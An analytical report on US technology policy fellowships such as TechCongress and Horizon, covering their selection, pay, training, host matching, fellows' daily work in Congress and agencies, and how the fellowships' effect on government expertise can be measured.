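TechCongress wants two to six years' experience for its early-career track and at least eight for its senior one, counting graduate study. People with seven years can apply for both. Moore told Bannan that early-career fellows had an impact "just as great" as senior ones, but he was recruiting for the early-career track at the time.

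Horizon is more cautious and limits its junior fellows to think tanks. An engineer two and a half years out of college could therefore advise a senator through TechCongress but probably not through Horizon. For 2027, Horizon also added a senior level for people with about twelve or more years of experience. It expects them to lead projects and advise senior officials.

Younger fellows cost less, have more years left to work in government and find a government salary easier to accept. Senior fellows can question a company's engineers as equals. They are also the safer choice for an office with no other technical staff, because nobody there would catch a junior fellow's mistakes. A junior fellow makes more sense in a committee or agency that already has an expert to supervise them.

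### Specialists, generalists and AI-only candidates

In its first years, TechCongress looked for people with science or engineering degrees or experience. Khan writes that it broadened its criteria as technology policy spread into areas such as housing and health care, and it has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists. For 2027, it hoped to recruit one or two people from climate and energy, government innovation, and science policy. Horizon accepts "deep self-study" as evidence of expertise. These looser criteria bring in useful people, but interviewers then have to check for knowledge that a degree would otherwise demonstrate.

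Specialists have the advantage when an office already knows what it needs. Emmy Ly, a security engineer who worked as a communications intern at TechCongress, advises newcomers to specialize in a narrow field because congressional offices rely on people who can explain new developments in depth.

The permanent jobs that fellows move into are usually much broader. TechCongress lists the subjects covered by five members of its 2025 class who became congressional staff. Dhruv Kathuria, an engineer interested in digital privacy, now handles labour, trade, manufacturing, consumer protection, telecommunications and emerging technologies for Representative Jan Schakowsky, an Illinois Democrat. Joshua Chavez, who came from defence hardware, covers defence technology, cybersecurity, telecommunications and trade for a Virginia Republican. The two who joined committees have narrower jobs, but none of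 the five works only on AI.

A candidate who wants to work only on AI may be ideal for a committee drafting an AI bill, and also appeals to a funder interested only in AI. The risk is that the office's priorities change. In 2024, TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship* sought experts with at least seven years' experience to help agencies carry out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Their placements were to start in August or September and last a year. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than halfway through that period.

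TechCongress has no published rule against single-issue applicants, but its general fellowship is a poor fit for them. Fellows start without a host office, and the one they join may need help with broadband or the electricity grid. A personal office with about eight people in Washington would struggle to accommodate someone who declines most of its work. Interviewers could ask candidates what they would do if their office dropped AI in the second month. Someone who would rather leave than learn about another subject is better suited to a specialist committee post or a think tank.

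### Screening and interviews

TechCongress asks for two essays, a technology policy memo, two references and a résumé with the applicant's name removed. Reviewers read the anonymized applications, then invite candidates to a 20-minute interview and, if that goes well, a 45-minute one. TechCongress checks references before making offers. It gives candidates an interview guide and tells them how many others have reached each round, but says the anonymous review prevents it from giving individual feedback.

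Horizon first asks applicants for answers of at most 100 words, according to Ogar (2026) in *Horizon Fellowship 2027 for Emerging Tech Experts (Funded)*. Interviews, reference checks and a short work test follow. Horizon pays candidates for the test, which makes it easier to ask people with jobs or children to do real work.

AI has made take-home writing less useful for selecting fellows. Khan says that TechCongress does not discourage applicants from using language models and finds them helpful for brainstorming and editing, but that its reviewers notice when a model has written the personal answers. They presumably notice only the clumsy cases. A timed test, followed by questions about the candidate's reasoning, would be harder to fake than a take-home memo.

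Both sponsors want more than technical skill. Moore gave Bannan four criteria: technical ability, skill at explaining technology to lay people, teamwork, and a plan for using the fellowship to change one's career. He likes candidates who explain technology with stories and metaphors, and suggests comparing an IP address to a phone book. An IP address is closer to a single number in the book. A member of Congress may well repeat a fellow's metaphor in a hearing, so interviewers should check that a candidate's explanations are correct as well as clear.

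The fourth criterion serves the long-term aim of building a pool of technical public servants more than the host's immediate needs. It also favors people who are good at talking about their careers. A sponsor that mainly wants to help offices quickly could give it less weight and the work test more.

Critics have alleged that Horizon's early selection favoured people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Anonymous scoring against published criteria would make such a charge easier to check.

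### Pay and whom it excludes

Horizon paid fellows in its 2026 cohort $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care. It raised the $113,000 rate by 15 percent for 2027, according to the call reproduced by Binghamton University. The TechCongress rates below come from two of its own documents, *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* for the early-career rate and a job advertisement (2026) for the senior rate.

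| Level, 2027 | Usual experience | Pay at an annual rate | Money for health or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon junior fellow | Under 3 years, no doctorate | $78,000 | $17,000 |
| Horizon fellow | 3 years or more, or a doctorate | $130,000 | $17,000 |
| Horizon senior fellow | 12 years or more | $190,000 or more | $17,000 |
| TechCongress early-career fellow | 2 to 6 years | $78,000 | Up to $5,100 |
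| TechCongress senior fellow | 8 years or more | $100,600 | Up to $5,100 |

Horizon would pay someone with five years' experience $147,000 a year in salary and benefits money, while TechCongress would pay at most $83,100. The early-career TechCongress fellowship also pays for only ten months, or $65,000 in total, with an optional two-week extension. TechCongress also offers up to $2,000 each for relocation, the first month's housing, travel and professional development, plus $500 for work clothes. Horizon offers up to $3,000 each for relocation and professional development.

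Some other congressional fellowships pay much less. The ReNew Democracy Foundation offers $5,500 a month for nine months in a House office in 2027. The Asian Pacific American Institute for Congressional Studies (APAICS) pays $3,700 a month, or $44,400 over a year. Washington is so expensive that this pay largely restricts the APAICS fellowship to people with savings, a working partner or help from their parents.

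A single person just out of graduate school can manage on TechCongress's early-career rate. That is much harder for someone with children or a mortgage, who would also have to move to Washington for less than a year with no guaranteed job at the end. The median American software developer earned about $133,000 in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and engineers at the leading AI companies often earn several times that. Horizon's main rate is close to that median, so a typical developer could accept it without losing much income. An experienced AI researcher would still take a large pay cut at Horizon's senior rate.

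Higher fellowship pay can make it harder for fellows to stay in Congress afterwards. A House office can spend an average of about $95,000 per staff member, including the chief of staff. A Horizon fellow on $130,000 would probably have to take a large pay cut to stay in a personal office, while a TechCongress fellow on $78,000 might get a rise. A sponsor could widen its pool of applicants with less of this drawback by adding an allowance for dependants instead of raising everyone's salary.

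The sponsors also differ on immigration status. TechCongress accepts only US citizens and people eligible for the DACA programme, which protects some immigrants who arrived as children. According to a notice from Rutgers University, Horizon asks that fellows be eligible to work in the United States, though some hosts may be stricter.

### Training

Both programmes teach people who already know technology how government works. TechCongress's 2026 orientation began with the structure of Congress, the powers of its committees, how a bill becomes law, and the outside groups that try to influence it. In the second week fellows practised writing memos and learned about official letters and how to plan a hearing. Former fellows took them through real cases, including work on data privacy for the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The last few days covered how to research and approach a possible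 host.

TechCongress also says its orientation includes visits to universities, civil society groups and technology companies. Fellows will hear from all of these groups once they start work, and it helps to compare their arguments before any of them asks the office for something.

Horizon spreads its training over ten weeks and covers how the federal government works, memo writing and policy analysis. In its 2026 call, Horizon also promised teaching on "AI and biosecurity policy debates", a phrase missing from the 2027 call. The slower pace gives fellows heading to an agency time to absorb unfamiliar rules. TechCongress's three weeks together in Washington are better for making friends in the class and meeting congressional staff, and fellows use the lessons within weeks.

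Neither course can prepare a fellow for how a particular office works. Julie Lin, a hardware engineer who left Microsoft and became a TechCongress fellow in 2022, found that nobody in Congress had a plan for a newcomer's first 30 or 90 days. Staff passed on much of what she needed by word of mouth, and some of it got lost. Before the fellow arrives, a sponsor can ask the host to name a supervisor, choose two or three first assignments and arrange access to shared files. The sponsor can also put the fellow in touch with someone who has worked in that office.

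### Matching fellows with hosts

TechCongress and Horizon help fellows find hosts rather than assigning them. TechCongress holds an event on Capitol Hill where fellows meet interested offices, then sets up interviews. Horizon's fellows decide which hosts to approach, and its staff make introductions, comment on applications and help fellows practice for interviews. Horizon says most fellows get several offers.

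By assigning fellows, the sponsor could send people where the need is greatest, including offices that few applicants have heard of, and could guarantee an even split between the parties. TechCongress says equal numbers join Democratic and Republican offices, but its class of 2026 was divided eight to six.

Mutual choice is still better for most programmes. Supervisors are more likely to give serious work to fellows they picked, and fellows are less likely to leave an office they picked. Mutual choice also limits the influence of the sponsor and its funders, who would face more suspicion if they decided which senator got which expert. The sponsor keeps some influence through the introductions it makes, but could reduce it by showing every fellow the full list of interested offices.

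Under this system, popular offices will tend to get the fellows. A sponsor that wants to place fellows in neglected offices can recruit those offices before the fellows arrive and ask each for a short job description. Security rules also narrow the choice. TechCongress does not require a clearance, but warns that committees whose work requires one may be reluctant to take fellows. Its AI fellows in agencies had to pass a federal background check before starting, so agency placements need extra time.

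Horizon and TechCongress both advertise near-perfect placement rates, but both claims need some qualification. Horizon's call for 2026 and its January 2026 job advertisement gave the rate as 100 percent. By July, after the 2026 cohort's matching season, Horizon had changed this to "nearly 100%", which suggests that at least one of the 35 fellows had not found a host. Its rate also includes placements at think tanks, so it does not show how likely an applicant is to get a job in government. TechCongress says no fellow has ever failed to find a placement, but it reported sixteen arrivals in January 2026, while Khan counts fifteen placements. The sixteenth fellow may have withdrawn or started late.

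### Cost per fellow

The clearest public cost figure is the $2,869,940 that Open Philanthropy recommended for fifteen fellows in 2022, or about $191,000 each. The total covered grants to the fellows and to some of their hosts, and other programme costs. Open Philanthropy did not publish a breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how much went on salaries or whether the total included its own staff's time.

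The figure leaves out the time that host offices spent supervising fellows and the higher salaries that some fellows gave up. It also averages over two quite different groups, since five of the fifteen fellows went into government and the other ten went to think tanks. A funder who values only the government placements would have paid about $574,000 for each one, though this overstates the cost if some of the other ten fellows entered government later.

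Costs have risen since then. A mid-level Horizon fellow in 2027 can receive $153,000 in salary, stipends and relocation money. At $191,000 per fellow, that would leave $38,000 for payroll taxes, selection, training and staff, which looks tight. A senior fellow's package starts at about $213,000 before any of those costs.

TechCongress is cheaper because it pays less and its early-career term is shorter. The stipend and all allowances come to about $78,000 for an early-career fellow and $114,000 for a senior one, before staff and training. The Knight Foundation's $2.5 million was meant to help place up to 120 fellows, or about $21,000 each. That is less than a third of an early-career stipend, so other funders must have been expected to pay most of the cost. Total spending divided by the number of fellows who started in government is therefore a better basis for comparing programmes than the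 size of one donor's grant.

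## What fellows do in a congressional office or agency

Most fellows in Congress spend their time on letters, hearings and meetings, and few of them write laws. The most detailed evidence comes from Shorr's *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (2018), an evaluation based on interviews with ten TechCongress fellows and seven of the senior staff who supervised them. TechCongress was much smaller then, with six fellows in its 2018 class, but later fellows describe much the same work.

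### How the evaluation worked

David Shorr interviewed both fellows from the first class, in 2016, three from 2017, and five who were still serving in 2018. He waited until the serving fellows were in their third month so they would have some experience to discuss. He also interviewed seven supervisors, four Democrats and three Republicans. One had managed two fellows, so Shorr heard a supervisor's account for eight of the ten fellows. He usually spoke to the fellow before the supervisor, which let him compare their accounts.

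TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, wanted the evaluation to show how fellows could be more useful to their offices. Shorr says he did not set out to judge performance or look for weaknesses, which a typical evaluation would do. He put his suggested corrections in a separate confidential report. The supervisors had also chosen to take a fellow and had received a free staff member, so they had reason to be generous. Shorr did not compare their offices with offices that had no fellow. The praise he collected therefore deserves less weight than the complaints. The details of daily work are the most useful part, because nobody had much reason to make them up.

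### Letters, hearings and bills

Shorr asked each fellow which tools they had used to get something done.

| Tool | Fellows who named it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Letters | 7 |
| Staffing hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions | 1 |
| Amendments | 1 |
| Commissioning studies | 1 |
| Finding information quickly | 1 |

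These counts do not show how fellows divided their hours. Shorr asked about their most significant work, so they may well have left out routine memos. Half were also only in their third month, which is early to be working on a bill. Even so, the gap between letters and bills is too large to ignore, and applicants may not expect it, because the job description that America's Future (2026) reproduces from TechCongress lists "writing legislation" among a fellow's duties.

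A member of Congress can send a letter to a company or an agency without a vote or a chair's permission, and fellows quickly learn to draft them. The fellows disagreed about how much letters achieve. One told Shorr that they "shame the recipients into doing what you want them to do", while another thought an office that really cared about a problem should legislate. A letter probably works best when the recipient already has the power to fix the problem and would be embarrassed not to. It cannot give an agency new powers or impose a new legal duty on a company.

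Crystal Grant, a geneticist, joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's office in the summer of 2020. She chose to focus on letters and investigations because Democrats were in the minority and she doubted that a Warren bill could find 60 votes. In an essay for TechCongress, she says she worked on three bills, none of which was introduced. She reports more success with oversight, saying that her research into the statistical methods of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention led the agency to correct its estimate of the risk of death from COVID for people of colour. Her essay does not include the agency's reply, so it is hard to tell whether the agency would have found the error anyway.

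Finding a sponsor, allies and a willing committee for a bill can take longer than a fellowship lasts. One of Shorr's fellows worked on amendments to bills that already had a decent chance of passing. Another phoned offices that were pushing technology proposals the fellow thought misguided, and sometimes talked them out of it. Dissuading offices in this way may be among the most valuable things a fellow can do, but it leaves almost no public record.

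Fellows commonly work on hearings because offices often take them on to help with committee work. Shorr traced seven of the ten decisions to host a fellow to the member's committee assignments. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to Congress while Shorr was doing his interviews, and many members questioned him poorly. A fellow who had prepared their boss for the hearings blamed the lack of technical staff. Few people who watched the hearings would dispute that explanation. The fellow also thought their own office had done much better than most, though this is a self-assessment.

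Lars Erik Schonander's work for the Senate Small Business Committee shows how research can end up in a hearing. He used public sources to look for companies in the small-business research programme that had risky foreign ties. At a hearing, Senator Joni Ernst then named one of them, whose chief executive sat on the boards of several investment vehicles associated with a Chinese state-owned bank. Schonander also worked on a report about how the programme vets companies, and the report attracted press coverage. The hearing and the report are public, so an outsider could check what Ernst said, but not how much of the research was Schonander's.

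He also analysed data for colleagues, including data on federal contracts. The Congressional Research Service will analyse data for staff, but Schonander says data science is not its speciality. A fellow can fill that gap without taking a side on policy, which makes this a safe first assignment.

A fellow can still spend most of a fellowship using the tools at the bottom of Shorr's table. One fellow mainly commissioned studies from the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, and another mainly found information for colleagues on deadline.

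### Testing a lobbyist's claims

Congressional staff meet many people who want something. Ryan Nesselrodt, a physicist who worked for Representative John Garamendi, had one or two meetings on a light day and ten or eleven on a busy one, according to APS News' *Applying physics to national security on Capitol Hill* (2026). Some of the people Shorr interviewed described committee offices with almost constant visitors. Both fellows and supervisors told him that having a technologist in meetings helped, and he calls the fellows "polite-but-firm bullshit detectors".

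A company's lobbyist might say that its software can tell children from adults online with 95 percent accuracy. If 5 percent of the users are children, software that labelled everyone an adult would also be 95 percent accurate while catching no children. A fellow who knows this will ask what share of the children the software catches, how many adults it wrongly blocks, who ran the test, and whether the office can see the results. If the lobbyist doesn't know, the fellow can ask for a written answer from the company's engineers and show it to an independent researcher.

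Questioning a visitor is easier in private than at a hearing, where a senator may have only five minutes for questions and the witness has more reason to perform for the cameras. But privacy makes the benefit hard to check, since only the people in the room know whether the fellow's questions changed anyone's mind.

In *A Day in the Life of a TechCongress Fellow*, Anna Nickelson, a roboticist who spent 2025 in Senator Ben Ray Luján's office, recalls asking lobbyists technical questions that showed their company was not really trying to solve the problem. She does not name the company or the problem. She could also explain to colleagues why AI companies spend millions protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model.

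### The first two months

Fellows often take on responsibility sooner than people expect. One of Shorr's fellows noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to update privacy protections as the law required. Two months into the fellowship, another took over a departing colleague's job until the office found a replacement. A senior committee staffer said a third fellow was ready to take his own meetings after a couple of months.

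Fellows can do this because they already know the technology. They mostly need to learn what an office can do with that knowledge, which they pick up by watching colleagues. The fellow who was soon taking his own meetings said nobody deliberately taught him anything. He took small jobs from people who had too many and admitted that "in the beginning I probably created more work for them".

Fellows are given responsibility quickly partly because these offices are short of staff. An office that gives a newcomer a departed colleague's work may have nobody else to do it, so early responsibility is good evidence that a fellow is useful but weaker evidence that the fellow's work is good.

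Two months of learning takes up about a quarter of the time today's early-career TechCongress fellows spend in an office, and fellows don't reach their best by then. When Shorr asked about longer fellowships, people described fellows becoming fully effective after a year. They preferred optional extensions to a longer standard term, which seems right, since optional extensions let both sides end a poor match on time.

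### Where fellows go wrong

Engineers who know one field well can be too confident in another. One of Shorr's fellows disagreed with two other fellows, one current and one former, about an issue in his own field. Seeing this problem as the expert made him more careful about subjects he didn't know. An office without technical staff may assume that someone who understands encryption also understands medical software.

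A more common complaint was that fellows judged ideas only on their merits. One supervisor said fellows often lack "the ability to apply a political filter" and wanted them to ask whether a proposal would get attention and whether constituents would understand what it did for them. Fellows also have to know the habits of their office's party. Shorr heard that Democrats tended to press companies harder and Republicans tended to press agencies harder, and one fellow warned that staff who departed from this pattern should expect pushback.

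The supervisors disagreed about how involved fellows should be in politics. One office kept them away from politically charged subjects. Another senior staffer thought fellows had better political instincts than people assumed. Avoiding charged subjects protects a fellow's reputation for neutrality, but it would be hard to do in AI policy in 2026, when the parties disagree about state laws, chip exports and much else. A better rule is to let fellows work on contested bills and leave party tactics to permanent staff.

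Newcomers can also misunderstand the job. One fellow at first thought that people in Congress had grand ideas but no ability to carry them out, and that their endless conversations only looked like work. The fellow later realised that staff were comparing competing views before advising someone very powerful. Christensen, a 2025 fellow quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *2025 Congressional Fellows reflect on their terms*, thought that Congress's speed depended more on political capital, public opinion and individual members' beliefs than on procedure.

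Fellows sometimes struggle because of the office they join. One fellow told Shorr that success meant "doing something cool that the boss gets credit for", and that colleagues were competing fiercely to do it, which makes a talented fellow another rival. Several fellows wanted TechCongress to be much blunter about which offices to avoid. At a minimum, it can tell fellows what happened to the previous fellow in an office.

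Supervisors did not think that offices were wasting fellows' skills, but this is one of the less reliable findings because saying otherwise would have meant admitting their own failure.

### The fellow who credited activism

One of the fellows with the most policy experience rejected the basic idea behind TechCongress. This fellow told Shorr, "I'm an activist more than a technologist", and said engineering was not the reason for their success. In the fellow's view, activists know how to choose a target and break a problem into manageable pieces. Engineers know far more than an office can use, and that knowledge is worthless without a sense of how policy gets made.

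If the fellow is right, a sponsor should recruit experienced campaigners and teach them some technology. Shorr instead recommends that a class include one or two technologists with a background in advocacy who can guide the others, since there are too few to fill a class. He also notes that a general technologist cannot simply replace someone who knows the subject, as the dispute between the three fellows showed.

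This fellow was both an engineer and an activist, so the case cannot show which background made the fellow useful. That would require a comparison with an equally skilled activist who had no technical training, and Shorr's sample did not include one. Some of the other fellows were new to policy when they arrived and still became useful within weeks, so prior activism is not essential.

Whether a fellow needs political or technical skill probably depends on the task. Getting a bill moving or persuading other offices to sign a letter is mostly campaigning, so an activist has an advantage. Catching a misleading accuracy figure takes technical knowledge. There is therefore a good case for teaching engineers strategy, but offices still need engineers.

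Hiring activists also carries a risk the fellow did not mention. Someone who arrives with a cause may pursue it regardless of what the host wants. Shorr's supervisors liked fellows who brought their own ideas and pushed the office a little, but the member still has to set the office's direction.

### An AI fellow in Senator Luján's office

Nickelson's account describes a 2025 fellowship with Senator Luján, who sat on the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee held a hearing or a markup (a meeting to amend and vote on bills) almost every week. Halfway through the fellowship, it was on its twelfth markup of the year, while another fellow was excited about their own committee's first.

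The fellow and her colleagues spent two to five days on a briefing memo for each hearing that Senator Luján planned to attend. They researched the topic and the witnesses, met constituents and interest groups, and reviewed the senator's past statements on the subject. They then cut their findings to a few pages and wrote questions that he could ask, and a witness could answer, within five minutes. Luján was the senior Democrat on the telecommunications subcommittee, and the team also chose and prepared the Democrats' witness for its hearings.

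News often disrupted the plan. She once rewrote hearing questions while brushing her teeth because a flood had hit New Mexico. Longer projects, including bills, had to wait for the recess, when members leave Washington. Bills, unlike hearings, usually have no set date, which helps explain why so few of Shorr's fellows had worked on one.

Her biography credits her with "substantial contributions" to two bills, the LISTOS Act and the TEST AI Act, the second of which deals with testing AI systems. Luján had already introduced a version of the TEST AI Act in 2023, so she was improving an existing idea. Neither her essay nor her biography says which provisions she wrote. She also says that a question she helped write caused an uproar on Twitter, but she doesn't identify the question.

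It is well established that she held the post and covered AI. Her description of the memo process is detailed and matches what other fellows report, so there is little reason to doubt it. The only sources for how much she contributed to the two bills are she and TechCongress. Luján's legislative director could confirm their account in a few sentences, and sponsors would have much better evidence if they routinely asked hosts for such statements.

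### The hearing with Sam Altman

TechCongress lists "helping organize" the Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, among its fellows' achievements. The hearing took place on May 16, 2023, before the Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened it by playing an AI-generated speech in his own voice, according to Connecticut Public's *A leader in artificial intelligence is urging Congress to regulate it* (2023).

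Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and the scientist Gary Marcus. He endorsed independent audits and suggested licensing and testing for models above a certain level of capability, according to Tech Brew's *Washington has eyes on AI, tech talent, and data sharing* (2023). He also proposed an international agency to regulate AI. Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) described the senators as understanding the dangers of AI and not wanting to repeat their mistakes with social media.

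The public record of the hearing does not show what part the fellows played. TechCongress says they helped to organise it, but names no fellow and no task. Their help could have been anything from choosing the witnesses and writing the chairman's questions to booking the room. TechCongress did have fellows in Congress that spring. It announced that one of them, Andre Barbe, covered AI for the minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, but that committee did not hold the hearing.

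Other people with similar jobs make it harder to assign credit. FeedBagel's *How a billionaire backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a summary of reporting by Politico, says Blumenthal's office had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI. That does not show that this fellow worked on the hearing either. A memo naming its author, or a statement from the subcommittee's staff, would settle who did what.

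Even then, it would be hard to say what the fellows changed. Blumenthal wanted to hold hearings on AI, and Altman was willing to testify, so the hearing would very likely have happened without them. They could still have made the questions sharper, a smaller claim that someone could test by comparing the fellows' drafts with the transcript.

Liana Keesing, an electrical engineer from Stanford University, joined another Senate committee, Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, as a student fellow in the summer of 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) reports that on her first day she suggested a hearing on how the government buys AI, and the committee agreed. She helped prepare the hearing and then stayed on to work on a possible bill. This account also comes from the fellow's sponsor, Stanford's institute for AI research, but it is clearer and easier to check because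 it names a person, a proposal and a result.

### Writing AI guidance at the White House budget office

Another Stanford student, Avi Gupta, spent the same summer at the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The programme's placements last ten weeks, so his experience is only a rough guide to a year-long fellowship, but there are few other public accounts of what a technically trained fellow did in the executive branch.

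Gupta first worked on draft guidance about how agencies should manage AI risks, which involved talking to almost every major agency. He also answered questions from Congress. Generative AI then became a priority for the Biden administration, which decided to issue an executive order. Gupta's small team knew about AI, and he says he "ended up playing a role in drafting that executive order". President Biden signed it on October 30.

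Gupta was in an office that worked on the White House executive order on AI, at a time when few people there knew much about AI. The headline over his part of the Stanford HAI article, "Drafting a White House Executive Order on AI", suggests a larger role than he describes. Many offices contribute to an executive order, and he does not claim to have written any particular passage. Given the length of his placement, he had probably left before the final weeks of editing. The order lasted less than fifteen months.

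Gupta's job changed because the administration's priorities changed, and he was useful because he was already there. An agency fellow can have a large effect in a short time if a decision is imminent. A fellow who arrives a year earlier, or works in an office that nobody consults, may do equally good work without affecting any decision.

There is less to learn from Horizon's agency fellows. One was a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that handles export controls. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Horizon's profile of him says he researched whether export controls could reduce risks where AI and biology meet. That describes his subject, but not whether the bureau changed a rule or a licence because of his research. The same article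 suggests that a Horizon fellow may have influenced the GAIN AI Act, a Senate bill on chip exports, but the senator's office did not answer the Examiner's questions.

### Telling by the third month that a placement is failing

Nobody has tested which early signs predict a failed fellowship. Shorr found that good fellows were doing real work within two months, so the third month is a sensible time to check on a placement. The sponsor should talk to the fellow and the supervisor separately, as Shorr did, and ask each for examples. A letter the member has signed, or a meeting the fellow ran alone, is much better evidence than being told "It's going well."

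Colleagues normally rewrite most of what a fellow produces in the first weeks. If they are still doing so later, that is the clearest warning sign, and the fellow probably needs smaller tasks and faster comments, such as a one-page memo that the supervisor corrects the same day. A former fellow from the same chamber can also read drafts before the office sees them, as long as the drafts contain nothing confidential.

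Other fellows write well, but the office uses none of their work. They may keep returning to one ambitious proposal, or be unable to say why voters in the member's state would care about it. The supervisor can ask them to start every memo with a sentence on who will object, who might co-sponsor, and what the member gains. Sitting in on a few meetings with the press staff also helps. Shorr found that policy and communications staff often worked closely together.

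Overconfidence is harder to spot because it can look like competence. A fellow who has answered every technical question for two months without consulting an outside expert may be overconfident. The host can ask the fellow how sure they are of an answer and who knows more about the subject. The sponsor can help by keeping a list of former fellows and academics who will take a call at short notice.

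Sometimes the office is the problem, even though the fellow is doing well. The fellow may hear about meetings only after they happen, have no regular time with the supervisor, or spend most days answering the phone. The sponsor may be able to fix these problems by talking to the chief of staff. Colleagues may also be hiding work from one another to win the member's attention. Talking to the chief of staff is unlikely to fix that, because the fellow can't change how the office rewards people.

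In that case the sponsor should quickly offer a move. An early-career TechCongress fellow who changes offices at the end of the third month has only four or five months left, and will spend some of that time learning how the new office works. The sponsor should first try a committee that already knows the fellow from a joint letter or hearing. If the sponsor waits until the sixth month, it is usually better to agree on one useful project the fellow can finish, such as a report or a set of hearing questions, and to warn the next fellow about the office.

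## Measuring the effect on government's technical expertise

A placement can go well and still leave the office no better at judging technology after the fellow leaves. Sponsors' figures tend to combine four different things: how many fellows they placed, how many stayed in public-interest work, how many moved from the fellowship into government jobs, and whether any government body now knows or does something it otherwise would not. Only the last is a change in technical capacity, and neither TechCongress nor Horizon appears to publish a measure of it.

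### What the published figures count

By December 2025, TechCongress had placed 130 fellows. According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers*, 30 of them had become full-time congressional staff, and five more from the class of 2025 were about to. Together, these 35 made up 27 percent of all fellows. For the fourteen fellows of 2025, the rate was 36 percent.

The 27 percent leaves out fellows who took permanent jobs in federal agencies, so it understates the share who moved into permanent government jobs. It may also overstate how many former fellows work in Congress today. TechCongress says the 30 moved into staff jobs, but then describes all 35 as "serving as staffers". People leave congressional jobs quickly, so it would be surprising if everyone who had moved into one since the first class of 2016 were still there.

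An earlier figure makes this harder to interpret. The Politico article *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) quotes TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, as saying that two-thirds of fellows would like to stay in Congress and "just under a third are able to". TechCongress had placed nearly 100 people by then, so a third would be about 30. Two years later, it still gave 30 as the number who had stayed before the class of 2025 added five. Perhaps nobody from the class of 2024 stayed, or the count excludes people who later left Congress. Moore may also have meant a third of those who wanted to stay, which would be about 20 people. A list of names with start and end dates would show which explanation is correct.

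TechCongress also reports a second "two-thirds" figure, which is easy to confuse with the share who want to stay. TechCongress (2025) says that two-thirds of its alumni work in "the public sector and social impact spaces", and Roll Call describes the same group as having moved into public service and nonprofits. This category is loose. Victoria Houed, the former fellow in the Speaker's office, worked at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, before her jobs at the Commerce Department and the Recoding America Fund. All three jobs fit the category, but only one was in government, and she is presumably not among the 35.

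The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses a still broader category. When it had placed about 50 fellows, Founders Pledge reported that everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in "policy and public service roles", but warned that it was too early to judge the effect on careers. In its January 2026 job advertisement, Horizon claimed only "a large majority". In its call for 2027 fellows, which Binghamton University reproduces, Horizon puts the share of alumni who moved into full-time policy and government roles at over 90 percent. A small decline from 100 percent is to be expected as the number of alumni grows.

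The larger problem is that jobs at think tanks count as retention. If every fellow in the class Open Philanthropy funded in 2022 had stayed in their first placement, the programme could have reported 100 percent retention with only a third of them in government.

| Published figure | What counts as success | Share of whom | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress, 27% | A staff job in Congress | All 130 fellows placed by December 2025 | Whether all 35 still work there |
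| TechCongress, just under a third | Being able to stay in Congress | Fellows up to 2023, or only those who wanted to stay | Which of these groups Moore meant |
| TechCongress, two-thirds | A job in government or at a nonprofit | All alumni | How many are in government |
| Horizon, over 90% | A full-time job in policy or government | All alumni by July 2026 | How many are in government, and for how long |

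The gap between Horizon's 90 percent and TechCongress's 27 percent does not show that Horizon is three times as good at keeping people in government. Horizon counts jobs that TechCongress's figure excludes, and Horizon's alumni have had only a few years to leave, while some TechCongress alumni have had nearly a decade. To compare the two, a funder could ask each program what share of the fellows it placed in government held a government job one, three and five years after the fellowship ended.

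### How many would have entered government anyway

Even that number would not measure the fellowships' effect, because some fellows would have entered government anyway. The best evidence on this comes from other American programmes. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) compared fellows with finalists who did not become fellows. The 2,141 people in the study had applied to Foster America, Govern For America, the Presidential Management Fellows Program or the Public Rights Project. The researchers used public professional profiles to compare how each group's employment changed after it applied.

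In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap narrowed over time but was still there eight years after the programme began. Fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed overall. The finalists had gone to universities, consultancies, law firms and companies instead.

This is a large effect, and it is better evidence than any sponsor's retention rate. But 57 percent of the finalists also worked in government at some point in the following years. A sponsor that claims credit for every alumnus in public service is therefore probably counting many people who would have entered public service anyway, though later.

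The comparison is imperfect because selectors did not turn finalists down at random and may have been good at spotting who would stay. The programmes also differ from TechCongress and Horizon, since some of their host agencies could hire a fellow directly at the end, which a House office with a fixed budget and no vacancy cannot do. The 30-point difference may well be too high for Congress.

TechCongress and Horizon could repeat the study with their own finalists, whose names they already have. If 27 percent of fellows and, say, 10 percent of finalists became congressional staff, about 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. TechCongress has already placed more than 80 fellows.

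### Whether experienced staff make legislators more effective

If the long-term aim is to build a pool of experienced technical staff, it matters whether experience improves what Congress does. Political scientists have studied this mainly by counting bills. *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (Crosson, Lorenz et al., 2018) uses a score that combines how many bills a House member sponsors, how far each one gets, and how important it is, with an average of 1. The study covers 1997 to 2013 and mostly compares each member's scores over time, to test whether they rose when the member's legislative staff had worked in Congress for longer.

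Technical expertise rose so little for the average member that the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Gains were clearer in particular offices and from particular people.

| Five more years of experience | Change in the member's score |
|---|---|
| All legislative staff combined, committee chairs | About +14% |
| All legislative staff combined, first-term members | About +11% |
| The longest-serving legislative aide, all members | +17% |
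| The longest-serving legislative aide, committee chairs | +36% |

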